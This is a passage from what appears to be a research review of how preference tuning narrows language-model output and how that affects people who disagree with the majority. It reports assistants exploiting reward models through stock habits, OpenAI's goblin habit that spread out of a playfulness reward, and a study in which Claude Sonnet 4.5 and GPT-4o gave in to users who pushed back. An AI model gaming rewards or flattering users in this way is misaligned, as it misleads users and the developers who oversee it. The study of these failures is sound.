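If the proxy explanation is right, a better reward model should restore variety. Baldo and colleagues tested part of this prediction in the counselling task. They added about 15,000 comparisons in which the preferred reply had none of the bad habits they had found, and retrained the reward model. The assistant exploited the new reward model too, mostly through different habits. This shows that patching known errors is not enough, but it provides little evidence about a much more accurate reward model, because the new model was hardly more accurate than the old one on held-out comparisons (78.6% against 78.5%).

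Penalties written during training worked better. Every five steps, a language model examined 32 recent answers for habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and added a description of any new one to a list. A second model then checked every answer against the list, and each habit it detected lowered the answer's score by half a point. With these penalties, the assistant's final score for creative writing was 60.5 instead of 54.8. The model proposing penalties could compare answers, so it supplied information about repetition that the reward model lacked.

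### Do ordinary assistants show the signature?

Released assistants have lost diversity without obviously losing quality. In Karouzos and colleagues' study of Olmo 3, a judge preferred the base model's news summaries in 26% to 48% of comparisons and the finished assistants' summaries in 83% to 95%. The judge also strongly preferred the assistants' stories. These results would be hard to explain if training had only exploited errors in a score.

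Beating the base model does not rule out some exploitation of the proxy, though. On Gao and colleagues' curve, a model can be well past the peak and still be better than it was at the start, so the comparison shows only that training did more good than harm overall. Testing whether an assistant had passed its peak would require comparing it with earlier versions from the same preference tuning, using human or model judges that do not share the reward model's errors.

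True reward can also fall without rising first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a toy model with five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31 before optimisation. When the proxy overrates two rare, bad outputs, the average true reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls. When the proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common, the average true reward falls from the start. An error that favours common answers could therefore do damage without producing the usual rise and fall, and raters may make this kind of error.

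### Typicality bias

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a major cause of mode collapse lies in the preference data. It draws on psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful and of higher quality. If raters share these tendencies, they will favour familiar, predictable text over less familiar text that is just as good, which the paper calls typicality bias.

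They write the reward for an answer y as

r(y) = u(y) + α ln π₀(y)

Here u(y) is the answer's true usefulness, and π₀(y) is its probability under the base model, which they use as a measure of how typical it is. The bias has strength α. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels out.) When this reward goes into the formula for the best solution under a KL penalty, the typicality term becomes an extra power of π₀:

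π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) = π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(u(y)/β)

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so the tuned model's probabilities for these answers are proportional to the original ones raised to the power 1 + α/β. Tuning without the bias would keep the original ratios between their probabilities, but the bias makes the more typical answers gain probability relative to the others.

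Suppose a model has four jokes about coffee, all equally funny, and tells them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The table shows what happens at two strengths of bias relative to the penalty.

| | No bias (power 1) | α = β (power 2) | α = 4β (power 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 40% | 53% | 79% |
| Joke B | 30% | 30% | 19% |
| Joke C | 20% | 13% | 2.5% |
| Joke D | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Chance that two users hear the same joke | 30% | 39% | 66% |

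The average quality of the jokes is the same in every column. Typicality bias among equally good answers would therefore raise the reward and reduce variety without changing human ratings of single answers, so the usual test for proxy exploitation would not detect the bias.

To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters had scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They collected 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness score, and used two large base models to calculate how predictable each answer was per token. The more predictable answers tended to get higher helpfulness scores. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

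The 0.57 estimate must be divided by the answer's length before it goes into the exponent, because it is based on log probability per token and the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For jokes of 20 tokens, the equivalent coefficient would be 0.57/20, or about 0.03, which gives a power of about 1.3 at β = 0.1. For stories of 200 tokens, the power would be about 1.03. Without the division, the power would be 6.7, which would nearly eliminate jokes C and D. The adjusted figures still assume that a point of helpfulness in HelpSteer equals a point of reward in training, which may not be true. The test supports the direction of the effect, but its size in any real training run remains unknown.

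The explanation is also limited because a bias in preference data cannot directly affect a model before preference tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found scores of 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss therefore came before DPO. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Verbalized Sampling* still calls typicality bias a "fundamental, pervasive" cause. Given these figures, typicality bias could be a main cause only if SFT passed on a bias from older assistants.

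### Rater error or real taste?

HelpSteer's correctness scores leave out much of what makes an answer good. Two correct explanations can differ in clarity and in how pleasant they are to read, and text that is probable under a base model may be better organised. Correctness hardly matters for jokes and stories. The extra preference for typical text that Zhang and colleagues found could come from raters who mistook ease of reading for quality, which would be a bias. It could also come from raters who rightly valued clear writing or who enjoy the familiar, in which case the preference belongs in u(y), the true usefulness.

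*compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government platform for comparing language models, says that bias towards certain answer styles is difficult to separate from what users genuinely prefer.

If the raters' preference for typical text is a mistake, the narrowing is a kind of proxy exploitation. The flaw is in the raters' choices, which misrepresent what they value, rather than in the reward model, as is usual. The reward model represents those choices correctly, and making it more accurate would only reproduce the mistake. Developers would have to correct the data or subtract an estimate of the typicality term from each score, which would return the exponent to 1. If the preference is real, the same correction would override people's taste, and the narrowing would fit the view that training gives people what they want, though in an exaggerated form.

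The most direct way to separate the two explanations would be to have raters score clarity and enjoyment as well as correctness, and then compare answers that match on all three. If α fell close to zero, it would mean raters had been rewarding clarity or enjoyment. If α stayed near 0.57, the case that raters were making a mistake would be stronger.

Researchers could also vary familiarity while changing little else. For instance, they could give different raters the same story, with the heroine named Elara in one version and given an equally readable but rarer name in the other. They could also ask raters to choose again after a slower reading or after hearing about the bias. If raters prefer the familiar version by mistake, that preference should shrink once they notice it, but if it reflects their taste, it should mostly survive. If people rate the typical story higher but are less likely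 to finish it or ask for another like it, their first rating was probably a poor guide to what they enjoyed. But readers can also tire of something they liked, so refusing to read another would not by itself prove the first rating wrong.

### What a different prompt can recover

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, Verbalized Sampling, that needs no training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, each with its probability, and then picks one at random or according to the stated probabilities. They reason that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any prompt, so a request for one joke keeps producing the same joke. The most typical response to a request for a distribution of jokes is itself a distribution, which may resemble the spread of jokes in the base model. Their proof shows that this can happen if the stated probabilities are accurate,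 which has to be checked for each model.

In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary prompts. When the researchers asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", ordinary prompting gave three stories in which a woman called Elara vanished and a man called Liam noticed her side of the bed was cold. The method gave stories about an email from a childhood friend, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing at the turntables.

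People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The table compares ordinary prompts with Verbalized Sampling and with a plain request for several answers at once.

| | One answer | Several answers | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for several at once. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

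The base model's poems had a diversity score of 45.4%. After DPO, Tulu 3's poems scored 10.8% with ordinary prompts and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling, so the method recovered a little over half of the diversity that training had removed. Much of the variety had evidently survived training without appearing in the model's ordinary answers.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a starker version of this gap. They told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30% probability. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave the right proportions. Across five tasks of this kind, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap), the average error was 0.03 for describing the distribution and at least 0.43 for every method that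 drew one answer at a time.

The prompts stated the proportions, so describing them may have required little more than copying. Opinion polls were a better test because the model had to estimate the proportions itself. On 100 survey questions, GPT-4o had an average error of 0.22 when asked for the distribution of public opinion, and 0.46 when asked to answer as each of 100 different people. The model's information about the range of opinion was far from perfect, but much better than its simulated answers suggested.

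Jang and colleagues also found that raising the temperature cannot fix the problem. On some tasks, the model's preferred answer was more than a million times as likely as the next. Turning that gap into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2. Karouzos and colleagues had likewise found that making Olmo 3's reasoning models answer directly did not restore variety.

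These failures are compatible with the success of Verbalized Sampling. Adjusting the temperature or using direct answers leaves the request and the model's lopsided probabilities unchanged. Verbalized Sampling instead asks the model to write several alternatives in one response, and something outside the model chooses among them. It does not improve the model's answers to the original prompt. Users who know how to ask can therefore partly avoid the collapse at inference, but it remains for everyone who types "tell me a story". For a lasting repair, Jang and colleagues suggest changing the training objective to reward groups of answers.

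None of this shows that a flawed reward was responsible. Any process that pushed good alternatives far down the ranking without erasing them would leave the same gap between describing and sampling, including training on perfectly accurate preferences with a weak KL penalty. Jang and colleagues' comparison of base models with their tuned versions is more informative. Average sampling error rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral 7B, whose developers describe using SFT without RLHF. In OLMo 2, it rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after SFT, then to 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Preference tuning made the problem worse in OLMo 2, but the problem can appear without a reward model.

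### Where the repeated names come from

Recurring names make causes easier to study because researchers can search for a name in training data. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) associates Elara Voss with OpenAI's models, Aris Thorne with Gemini, and the pair Elena and Marcus with Claude. It cites Read, who found no trace of Elara Voss before language models and more than 62 books on Amazon with the name since. Read suggests that the surname came from a character in *World of Warcraft*, and another writer, Laforge, traces several recurring names to collections of science fiction used as training data. Such origins are hard to confirm for models whose training data are secret.

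Olmo 3's data are public, so Hamilton and Mimno could trace the lighthouse stories to particular training examples. At least one of their eleven words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those for DPO and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, say this completely attributes the pattern to its source documents. If so, the content of the training data would explain the pattern without any need to blame a reward.

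The evidence does not fully support that reading. Hamilton and Mimno concluded that the frequency of the words in training could not explain their dominance. "Elias" appeared about 53 times per million words in the post-training stories and 2,428 times per million in the generated ones. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers only Olmo 3's data, while the second covers four companies' models. Still, a model that only imitated its training stories would use the name far less often, so something amplified it. Nobody has retrained the model without those 3,053 stories to see whether "Elias" would disappear.

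Hamilton and Mimno counted the words only in the preferred answer of each pair, so the higher rate in the DPO data does not by itself show that the lighthouse stories won comparisons. If the words were just as common in the rejected answers, the comparisons gave DPO no signal to favour them. Counting the words in the rejected stories would be a simple way to test whether preferences played a part.

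Typicality bias does not obviously explain the choice of name either. "Elara" appears only about once per million words in the fiction in Olmo 3's pre-training data, and a preference for text to which the base model assigns high probability should favour more common names. The bias could still have strengthened the habit if SFT had already made Elara a likely name for a heroine, since the name would then appear more often in the preference pairs. In that case, the SFT examples would explain why the model favours Elara in particular, and preference tuning would help explain why it uses the name so often.

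Attempts to suppress the names point to the same division. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. With ordinary prompts, the chance that two randomly chosen characters had the same name averaged 7.3%. When the researchers gave models a list of banned names, the models settled on new favourites, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half. Jang and colleagues found the same pattern with numbers. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52%. Particular training examples may explain why Elara or 42 is the first favourite, but not why another replaces it once it is banned.

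Mozo Quesada and colleagues had more success when they separated naming from writing. The model wrote a story with placeholders for the names, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, as in Verbalized Sampling. This reduced the repetition by 89%. Keeping count of the names used and favouring sets with new ones brought the reduction to 95%. The method changes only the names, so it doesn't reduce the repetition of settings such as a lighthouse.

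OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward used in training. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's responses. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward used to train that personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problems.

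The reward was meant to encourage playfulness, and the model found an easy way to earn it. The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, where the reward had never applied. According to OpenAI, some of the rewarded answers became training examples for SFT, which made the model more likely to mention goblins and so put more goblins into the next round of examples. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used the words even more than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found many examples of them in GPT-5.5's SFT data.

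An outsider who searched only that SFT data would have blamed the examples and missed the reward that produced them. The same could be true of Elias, since much of Olmo 3's SFT data comes from older assistants.

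## Does the narrowing fail people who disagree with the majority?

An assistant that always tells the lighthouse story pleases 700 of the 1,000 families and disappoints the 300 who want trickster tales. Whether this wrongs the 300 depends on what the assistant owes people who disagree with the majority, a question with more than one reasonable answer.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish three ways for a model to be pluralistic, meaning able to represent diverse human values and perspectives. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the research that followed, apply all three to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their invented city, 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

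| Kind of pluralism | What the model should do | What it would tell residents |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Cover all the reasonable views in one answer | All three positions, every time |
| Steerable | Adopt a perspective on request | If someone asks it to put people with limited mobility first, an answer that argues consistently from that priority |
| Distributional | Give each answer as often as the population would | In 100 conversations, broad expansion about 50 times, exemptions 30 times and current access 20 times |

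The first kind is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Someone still has to decide where the window ends. If it is too wide, the model gives a fringe claim the same standing as a well-supported one.

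Overton pluralism suits advice, where people benefit from hearing considerations they had missed. Steerable pluralism suits customisation, and distributional pluralism suits researchers who want a model to stand in for survey respondents. One model may not be able to satisfy all three. For example, a model that always sets out every position never simply recommends broad expansion, although half of the residents would.

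This scheme suits opinions better than stories. A bedtime story cannot be both a lighthouse story and a trickster tale, so an assistant can cover several tastes in one answer only by listing ideas. If it tells a story instead, the 300 families get a trickster tale only if the assistant tells one when they ask or sometimes tells one unasked.

### What opinion surveys show

Sorensen and colleagues hypothesize that current alignment techniques can reduce distributional pluralism with respect to the population of internet users. They reason that when people online answer a question in different ways, a base model has to give each answer a probability close to its frequency to predict their text well. Later training does not tend to match probabilities to frequencies in this way.

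Sorensen and colleagues draw on two studies of survey questions. In the first, from 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared models from the GPT-3 and Jurassic families with respondents to the Pew Research Center's American surveys. Sorensen and colleagues report that the versions with post-training resembled the US population less than those without it.

The other study, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), covered countries beyond the United States. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues asked an Anthropic model, trained with RLHF and further trained on written principles, 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two cross-national surveys. They compared the probability the model gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia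 and some European and South American countries.

On some questions, the model's answers barely reflected people's disagreement. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. So the model's answer was far from Americans' answers too, although American opinions were among those it matched best.

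Asking the model to answer as someone from a particular country moved its answers towards that country's, but sometimes by stereotyping. About 31% of Russians and a similar share of Americans said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. By default, the model chose that answer 0.8% of the time. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from Russia would respond, it chose "morally unacceptable" 73.9% of the time and "morally acceptable" only 0.5% of the time, although 42.1% of Russians chose the latter. The instruction replaced one narrow distribution with another, yet the model would pass a test of steerability that checked only whether its answers changed.

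Durmus and colleagues had no base model for comparison, so their study cannot show that post-training caused the concentration. They varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find that it had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This is evidence against the idea that preference tuning alone decides which group's views prevail, but it does not settle how strongly the model concentrates on those views.

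Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, using the questions Durmus and colleagues had collected. They measured how far each model's answers were from a country's using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For Llama 2 13B, the distance from American answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and for Gemma 7B it rose from 0.36 to 0.52. Distances from Japanese and German answers rose by similar amounts. For GPT-3, the distance from American answers rose only from 0.40 to 0.42, but OpenAI had withdrawn the original models and the researchers could not be sure that the remaining two were a matched pair.

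For comparison, the researchers put the distance between Japanese and American opinion at 0.26. Even the base models were further than that from American opinion.

A model can also score well on this measure by being vague. Suppose a question splits people 60 to 40. A model that answers at random is at a distance of about 0.09 from them, while a model that gives the majority's answer 95% of the time is at about 0.37. The random model scores better even though its answers carry no information about what people think. Some of the base models' advantage could come from this kind of uncertainty, which Sorensen and colleagues partly acknowledge when they call for more work on the role of entropy. The tests support the hypothesis that tuned models concentrate too much, but they do not show that base models represented minorities well.

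### When one answer covers both sides

A multiple-choice question forces a model to pick a side, but an assistant in ordinary use does not have to. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) let models answer 434 controversial yes-or-no questions in their own words. They took five answers to each question from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and five from its chat version, and had GPT-4 classify every answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

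Most of the base model's answers took one side. The chat model presented both sides far more often, and its five answers to a question were much more likely to take the same stance. They also shared more wording, with an average overlap of 0.36 against 0.17 for the base model. The chat model was therefore much less diverse by measures that compare samples with one another, but its answers were about eleven times as long, and each covered more of the disagreement.

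Suppose a base model gives one position per answer, in the same proportions as the invented city's residents hold them. A resident who asks once has an 80% chance of not hearing the case for current access, and one who asks five times still has a 33% chance. If training makes the model set out all three positions every time, everyone who asks hears that case. The samples are then all alike, so the model fails completely as a simulation of the city, but as an adviser it serves the 20% who favor current access better than before.

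Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model was leaving out useful material. On 50 open-ended questions, they looked for content in the base model's answers that was missing from the chat model's answer. Base model answers with a lot of this content tended to be unhelpful. They conclude that the apparent loss of diversity is largely explained by quality control and by combining information into one answer. But GPT-4 judged both what was missing and what was helpful, so an unusual view that it rated unhelpful would not have counted as a loss.

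A "both" answer is also not always an improvement. One question in the set asks about dinosaurs on Noah's ark, where presenting two sides as equals would mislead. On questions of value, two sides may be too few, and the label "both" does not show whether the answer put the less popular view in terms its supporters would accept. The study still shows that low variety between samples is weak evidence that a model has suppressed anyone's opinion, so a critic has to read the answers to see what each one covers.

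### Training a model towards one side

A narrow default would matter less if people could easily get something else. For example, a vegan loses little if an assistant suggests recipes with meat but adapts once it learns that the user is vegan. In experiments published in October 2026, Dierking and colleagues tested whether post-training damages this ability to adapt.

The dataset contains 2,953 everyday decisions with two options each. The decisions cover six cultural dimensions from the work of social psychologist Geert Hofstede: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, competitive achievement, long-term orientation and indulgence. One decision is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Another, about hierarchy, is whether to defend your view against a team leader or defer to the leader's experience. Both options are reasonable, so a model that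 can give only one of them has lost a reasonable answer.

The researchers trained twelve copies of a model, one towards each side of each dimension. They kept every question about work and family out of training, along with a third of the rest, to see whether the effects would spread to new topics. They then recorded which side each copy chose when the prompt named no perspective, whether it followed each side when told to, and whether it could recognise which option expressed a given side. In the last two tests, a copy got credit for a question only if it answered correctly for both sides.

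The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 on questions that were not used in its training. The last column shows the results of a repair described below. The bottom two rows are based on free-text answers, which another model rated from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully supports the side in question.

| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
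| Follows both sides on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Default, in its own words | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Follows requests, in its own words | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The first row shows default collapse and the second shows steerability loss. Both were as severe for work and family as for the training topics. A model that had learned to favor individual goals at school also favored them at home, where it could no longer choose the collective option when told to.

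Dierking and colleagues asked whether the models failed to recognise which option the other side called for, or recognised it but did not choose it. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. They therefore trained the collapsed models only to recognise which option expressed which side. After a few updates, the models again followed steering towards either side, and most kept their trained default. The retraining also did some damage, leaving only 21% of free-form answers usable in one of the twelve copies.

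The researchers caution that this does not prove that failed recognition causes failed steering. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one could improve the other directly. A simpler explanation for the two scores falling together is that the model picks the trained side in any two-option question, whatever the instructions, which would give it a score of zero on both tests. The free-form answers suggest that something like this happened, and that the other view was still available but harder to elicit. When told to argue for the side they had been trained against, the final models still leaned toward that side, scoring 5.12, but they almost never chose it when given the two options.

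A smaller replication with political questions also weakens the link between failed recognition and failed steering. Dierking and colleagues took 719 questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagree. Before training towards one group, the model gave the liberal answer to 82% of the questions and could be steered to either group's answer on only 46%. After SFT towards one group or the other, this share fell to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. If failed recognition were the main reason for failed steering, steering should not have become worse as recognition improved.

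Other training methods had similar effects. Models trained with RLHF chose the trained side by default on 57% of questions with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, and on 91% with β = 0.01. In many of these runs, most of the model's probability was on text other than the two answer letters, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's default moved almost entirely to the trained side at every penalty the researchers tried. The share of questions on which it could follow both sides fell below 25% with the weakest penalty but stayed above 80% with the strongest. A developer can therefore give a model a firm default without taking away its ability to follow the other side.

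To test the effect of disagreement in the preference data, the researchers also reversed the preferred side on a random 25% of training questions and fitted a new reward model. Under the weakest KL penalty, the assistant chose the majority side on 93% of new questions, about the same as when the data were unanimous. With a 55/45 split, it did so on 70%.

These figures count only which option is more likely, so they don't directly measure how dominant the majority has become. A model that gave the majority side a probability of 75% on every question, and so reproduced the disagreement perfectly, would score 100%. The experiment does show that a reward model can learn a rule that fits three quarters of its data and favor the majority side on nearly every question. The formula for the best solution under a KL penalty is still better evidence of how far the assistant then exaggerates the majority.

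Dierking and colleagues say that their set-up does not describe deployed models. Developers combine many objectives and values in post-training, and few would train a model on a single value until it chose the same side every time. Each configuration was also trained only once. The experiments show that one-sided training can remove a model's ability to take the other side and that this loss is at least partly reversible, but they do not show how much of it has happened in the assistants people use.

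### Choosing the mix in advance

To prevent default collapse, Dierking and colleagues propose that developers state how often each perspective should appear and add a penalty for departing from that mix. If q is the target mix and p is the mix of perspectives in the model's answers, the objective becomes

average score − β KL(π‖π₀) − c KL(p‖q)

Here c is the strength of the new penalty. The best solution gives perspective s a share

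p*(s) ∝ p_R(s)^(1−w) q(s)^w, with w = c/(c + β)

where p_R is the mix that ordinary preference tuning would produce. The result is a compromise between the ordinary mix and the target, and w says how close it is to the target.

The new penalty has to be strong to bring the bedtime stories close to a developer's target of 70/30. At β = 0.1, ordinary tuning turns a 70/30 preference into about 4,800 lighthouse stories for each trickster tale. If c is also 0.1, the ratio falls to about 106 to 1, a change few of the 300 families would notice. If c is 0.9, it falls to 5 to 1, and it doesn't come close to the target until c is around 10.

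Dierking and colleagues also prove that the penalty changes only how often each perspective appears. Within a perspective, the answers keep the relative probabilities that ordinary tuning would give them. This helps a developer who wants to keep the quality that tuning brings, but it also leaves the narrowing within each perspective in place. For example, the 300 families might get their trickster tales, but the tales might all be about the same fox.

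The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses two language-model judges. One identifies prompts that touch on the dimension, and the other rates each answer on a scale between the two sides. To save computation, the method pools the ratings from all relevant prompts before comparing them with the target mix. In two preliminary tests, training moved the model towards the rewarded side of one dimension while bringing its answers on another closer to the target mix.

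If the target is pooled across prompts, a model could meet a 50/50 split by always taking the individualist side on questions about work and the collectivist side on questions about family. Everyone who asked about a job offer would still get the same advice. Dierking and colleagues argue that the mix across prompts is the more natural target because most users don't repeat a request. That is a fair point about one user, but it is less convincing when a thousand people each ask the same question once.

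Fitting a model directly to survey data is another option, and it works to some extent. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* describes a small Llama model trained on the proportions in which Americans chose each answer to political questions. On questions it had not seen, its average distance from the real proportions fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting the temperature by the same amount for every question reduced the distance only to 0.17. But the side effects of training were hard to predict. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively. This was one very small model, so larger ones may be less affected, but more proportionate opinions would not be worth the loss of creative writing.

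### Is a proportional mix fair?

These methods rest on an argument about fairness. Sorensen and colleagues point out that ordinary preference tuning treats differences between people as noise around an average, when those differences are often what matters. A 70% majority is a reason for an assistant to tell the lighthouse story more often, but it is hard to see how it could justify telling it 4,800 times out of 4,801.

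The case for letting the majority decide is strongest where a single answer has to serve everyone. A town that votes 55 to 45 for a bridge builds a whole bridge because it has to make one decision for everybody, and a developer choosing which requests a model should refuse is in a similar position. But an assistant usually does not have to give everyone the same answer. It can tell one family a lighthouse story and another a trickster tale just as easily.

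This doesn't mean that answers should match the population's proportions. Suppose the assistant ignores what it knows about each family and picks a story at random, with a 70% chance of the lighthouse story. On an average night, 490 of the 700 lighthouse families and 90 of the 300 trickster families get what they want. That makes 580 satisfied families, compared with 700 when the assistant always tells the lighthouse story. The trickster families do better than before, but each is still disappointed on seven nights out of ten. Giving every family the same chance would require telling each story half the time. An assistant that asked each family what it liked could satisfy all 1,000.

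A random draw serves an individual badly whenever there is a way to find out what that individual wants. Wu and Bodhwani point out more generally that matching a population does not guarantee a suitable answer for any one user. The problem is worse with opinions. A resident who asks whether to support car-free streets is looking for reasons, and gains little from hearing a position the model picked at random, even if the odds exactly matched the spread of opinion in the city.

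Matching proportions also requires choosing whose to use. For an assistant with users in every country, the population might be all of humanity, the user's country, the people who use the product or the people the answer affects. Each choice gives different targets. Americans and Russians, for example, differ by more than 40 percentage points on democracy and the economy. Sorensen and colleagues note that for many open-ended requests, nobody has data on how often people would give each response.

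A model can match a population's overall answers while misrepresenting the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equal groups answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other say yes. A model that swaps these percentages still matches the overall figure of 50% exactly. Checking each group separately would reveal the error, but surveys reach fewer people in smaller groups, so the figures for those groups are less certain.

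Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, object that the proportions themselves are not neutral. Existing inequalities help shape what people believe and which opinions surveys record, so a model that copies the proportions may copy the exclusions too. Opinions also shift, and a model trained on last year's survey will keep reproducing last year's opinions. Rather than abandon distributions, Ratto and colleagues want systems to weight perspectives by factors such as expertise and equity as well as numbers, and to show users whose views went into an answer. This makes the political choice visible, but somebody still has to make it, and opponents of weighting for equity will think it as biased as Ratto and colleagues think raw proportions are.

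Matching the proportions of views in a population can also give some views too much exposure. If 5% of the population holds a hateful view, a strictly distributional model would express it in one conversation out of twenty. Sorensen and colleagues suggest first limiting the answers to reasonable ones, which again raises the problem of who decides what is reasonable.

These objections are reasons not to make proportional output a general rule for assistants. They are much weaker against steerability, which needs no survey and lets the user choose the perspective. But steerability depends on users asking, and a family that has only ever heard lighthouse stories may not think to ask for anything else.

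### Disagreement under pressure

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that an assistant could satisfy all three standards on paper and still never confront anybody with a different opinion. They are concerned with sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with whoever is using them. If an assistant tells both supporters and opponents of car-free streets that they are right, its answers across the city are as varied as the residents' opinions, but each resident hears only agreement. On this view, what matters is whether the assistant still disagrees when a user pushes back.

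To test this, Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 short exchanges. In each, a user asks for guidance while expressing a debatable view, then insists on it without giving a new reason. In one, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The assistant explains why that is risky, the user calls it too cautious, and the assistant then endorses the plan.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of the exchanges. Three outside annotators judged that 18% of its changes of position were based on a new argument or consideration, while 49% were capitulation. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested on 100 of the exchanges, did so in 81% of those, and 62% of its changes were capitulation. Both models held firm more often in disputes about facts than in disputes about relationships or working life, where values matter most.

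The study is small, and both models are now old. Its design also probably exaggerates the problem. In a third of the exchanges the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it was not always a mistake. Annotators also had to record capitulation when they could not tell why a model had changed its position. This rule raises the capitulation figures, though Vishwarupe and colleagues treat them as a lower bound.

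They also question their own method, because judging whether a change was principled requires a view on what counts as a good reason. An annotator who accepts only published evidence will see capitulation where another sees proper respect for the user's experience or religious tradition. A measure of pluralism could therefore impose one group's standards of argument on everyone else.

Even so, steering an assistant can narrow what a user hears. When a user asks for the case against car-free streets, the assistant should make it, because that gives the user access to a perspective they wanted. If a user only mentions disliking car-free streets and the assistant makes the same case, it is answering a request the user didn't make, and the user may lose access to every other perspective. Training on users' approval will not easily teach a model the difference, because both users are likely to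 be pleased in the moment. A researcher who compared answers across users would also miss the problem, since the assistant would give different views to different people and so look highly diverse.

### Misaligned with whom?

A principal is a person on whose behalf an agent acts. An assistant has many principals, and they disagree. An assistant that serves only the majority may be misaligned with its principals as a group, depending on the kind of diversity loss.

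Steerability loss is the clearest case of misalignment. If a parent asks for a trickster tale and gets another story about a lighthouse, the assistant has failed to do what its user asked. It has probably failed its developer too, since developers want their assistants to follow harmless requests. We can call this misalignment without deciding how to weigh one group against another.

Default collapse is different because the user has not asked for anything in particular. If a developer set out to please the average user and succeeded, its assistant is aligned with the developer's target. The 300 families can fairly complain that the target was unjust because of whom the developer chose to serve. Default collapse is therefore a separate failure from proxy exploitation, and on a narrow definition of alignment it is not misalignment.

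The narrowing becomes misalignment if the developer has committed to serving people who disagree and has said how. Anthropic has made such a commitment by asking Claude to represent multiple perspectives where consensus is lacking, which is close to the Overton standard. The tuned Llama 2 model in Lake and colleagues' study did better than its base model by that standard, but worse by the standard of mirroring the population. Serving "all our users" is not yet a target that a model can meet or miss, because the users have not agreed on a rule for sharing one assistant.

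## What happens when many people rely on the same few models?

The 300 families who want trickster tales could switch to another company's assistant, but that helps only if its stories are different. If the leading assistants share the same narrow defaults, nearly everyone gets a similarly narrow range of output. People who write with these assistants may also pass the same patterns on to readers who never use one.

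### Do different companies' models give the same answers?

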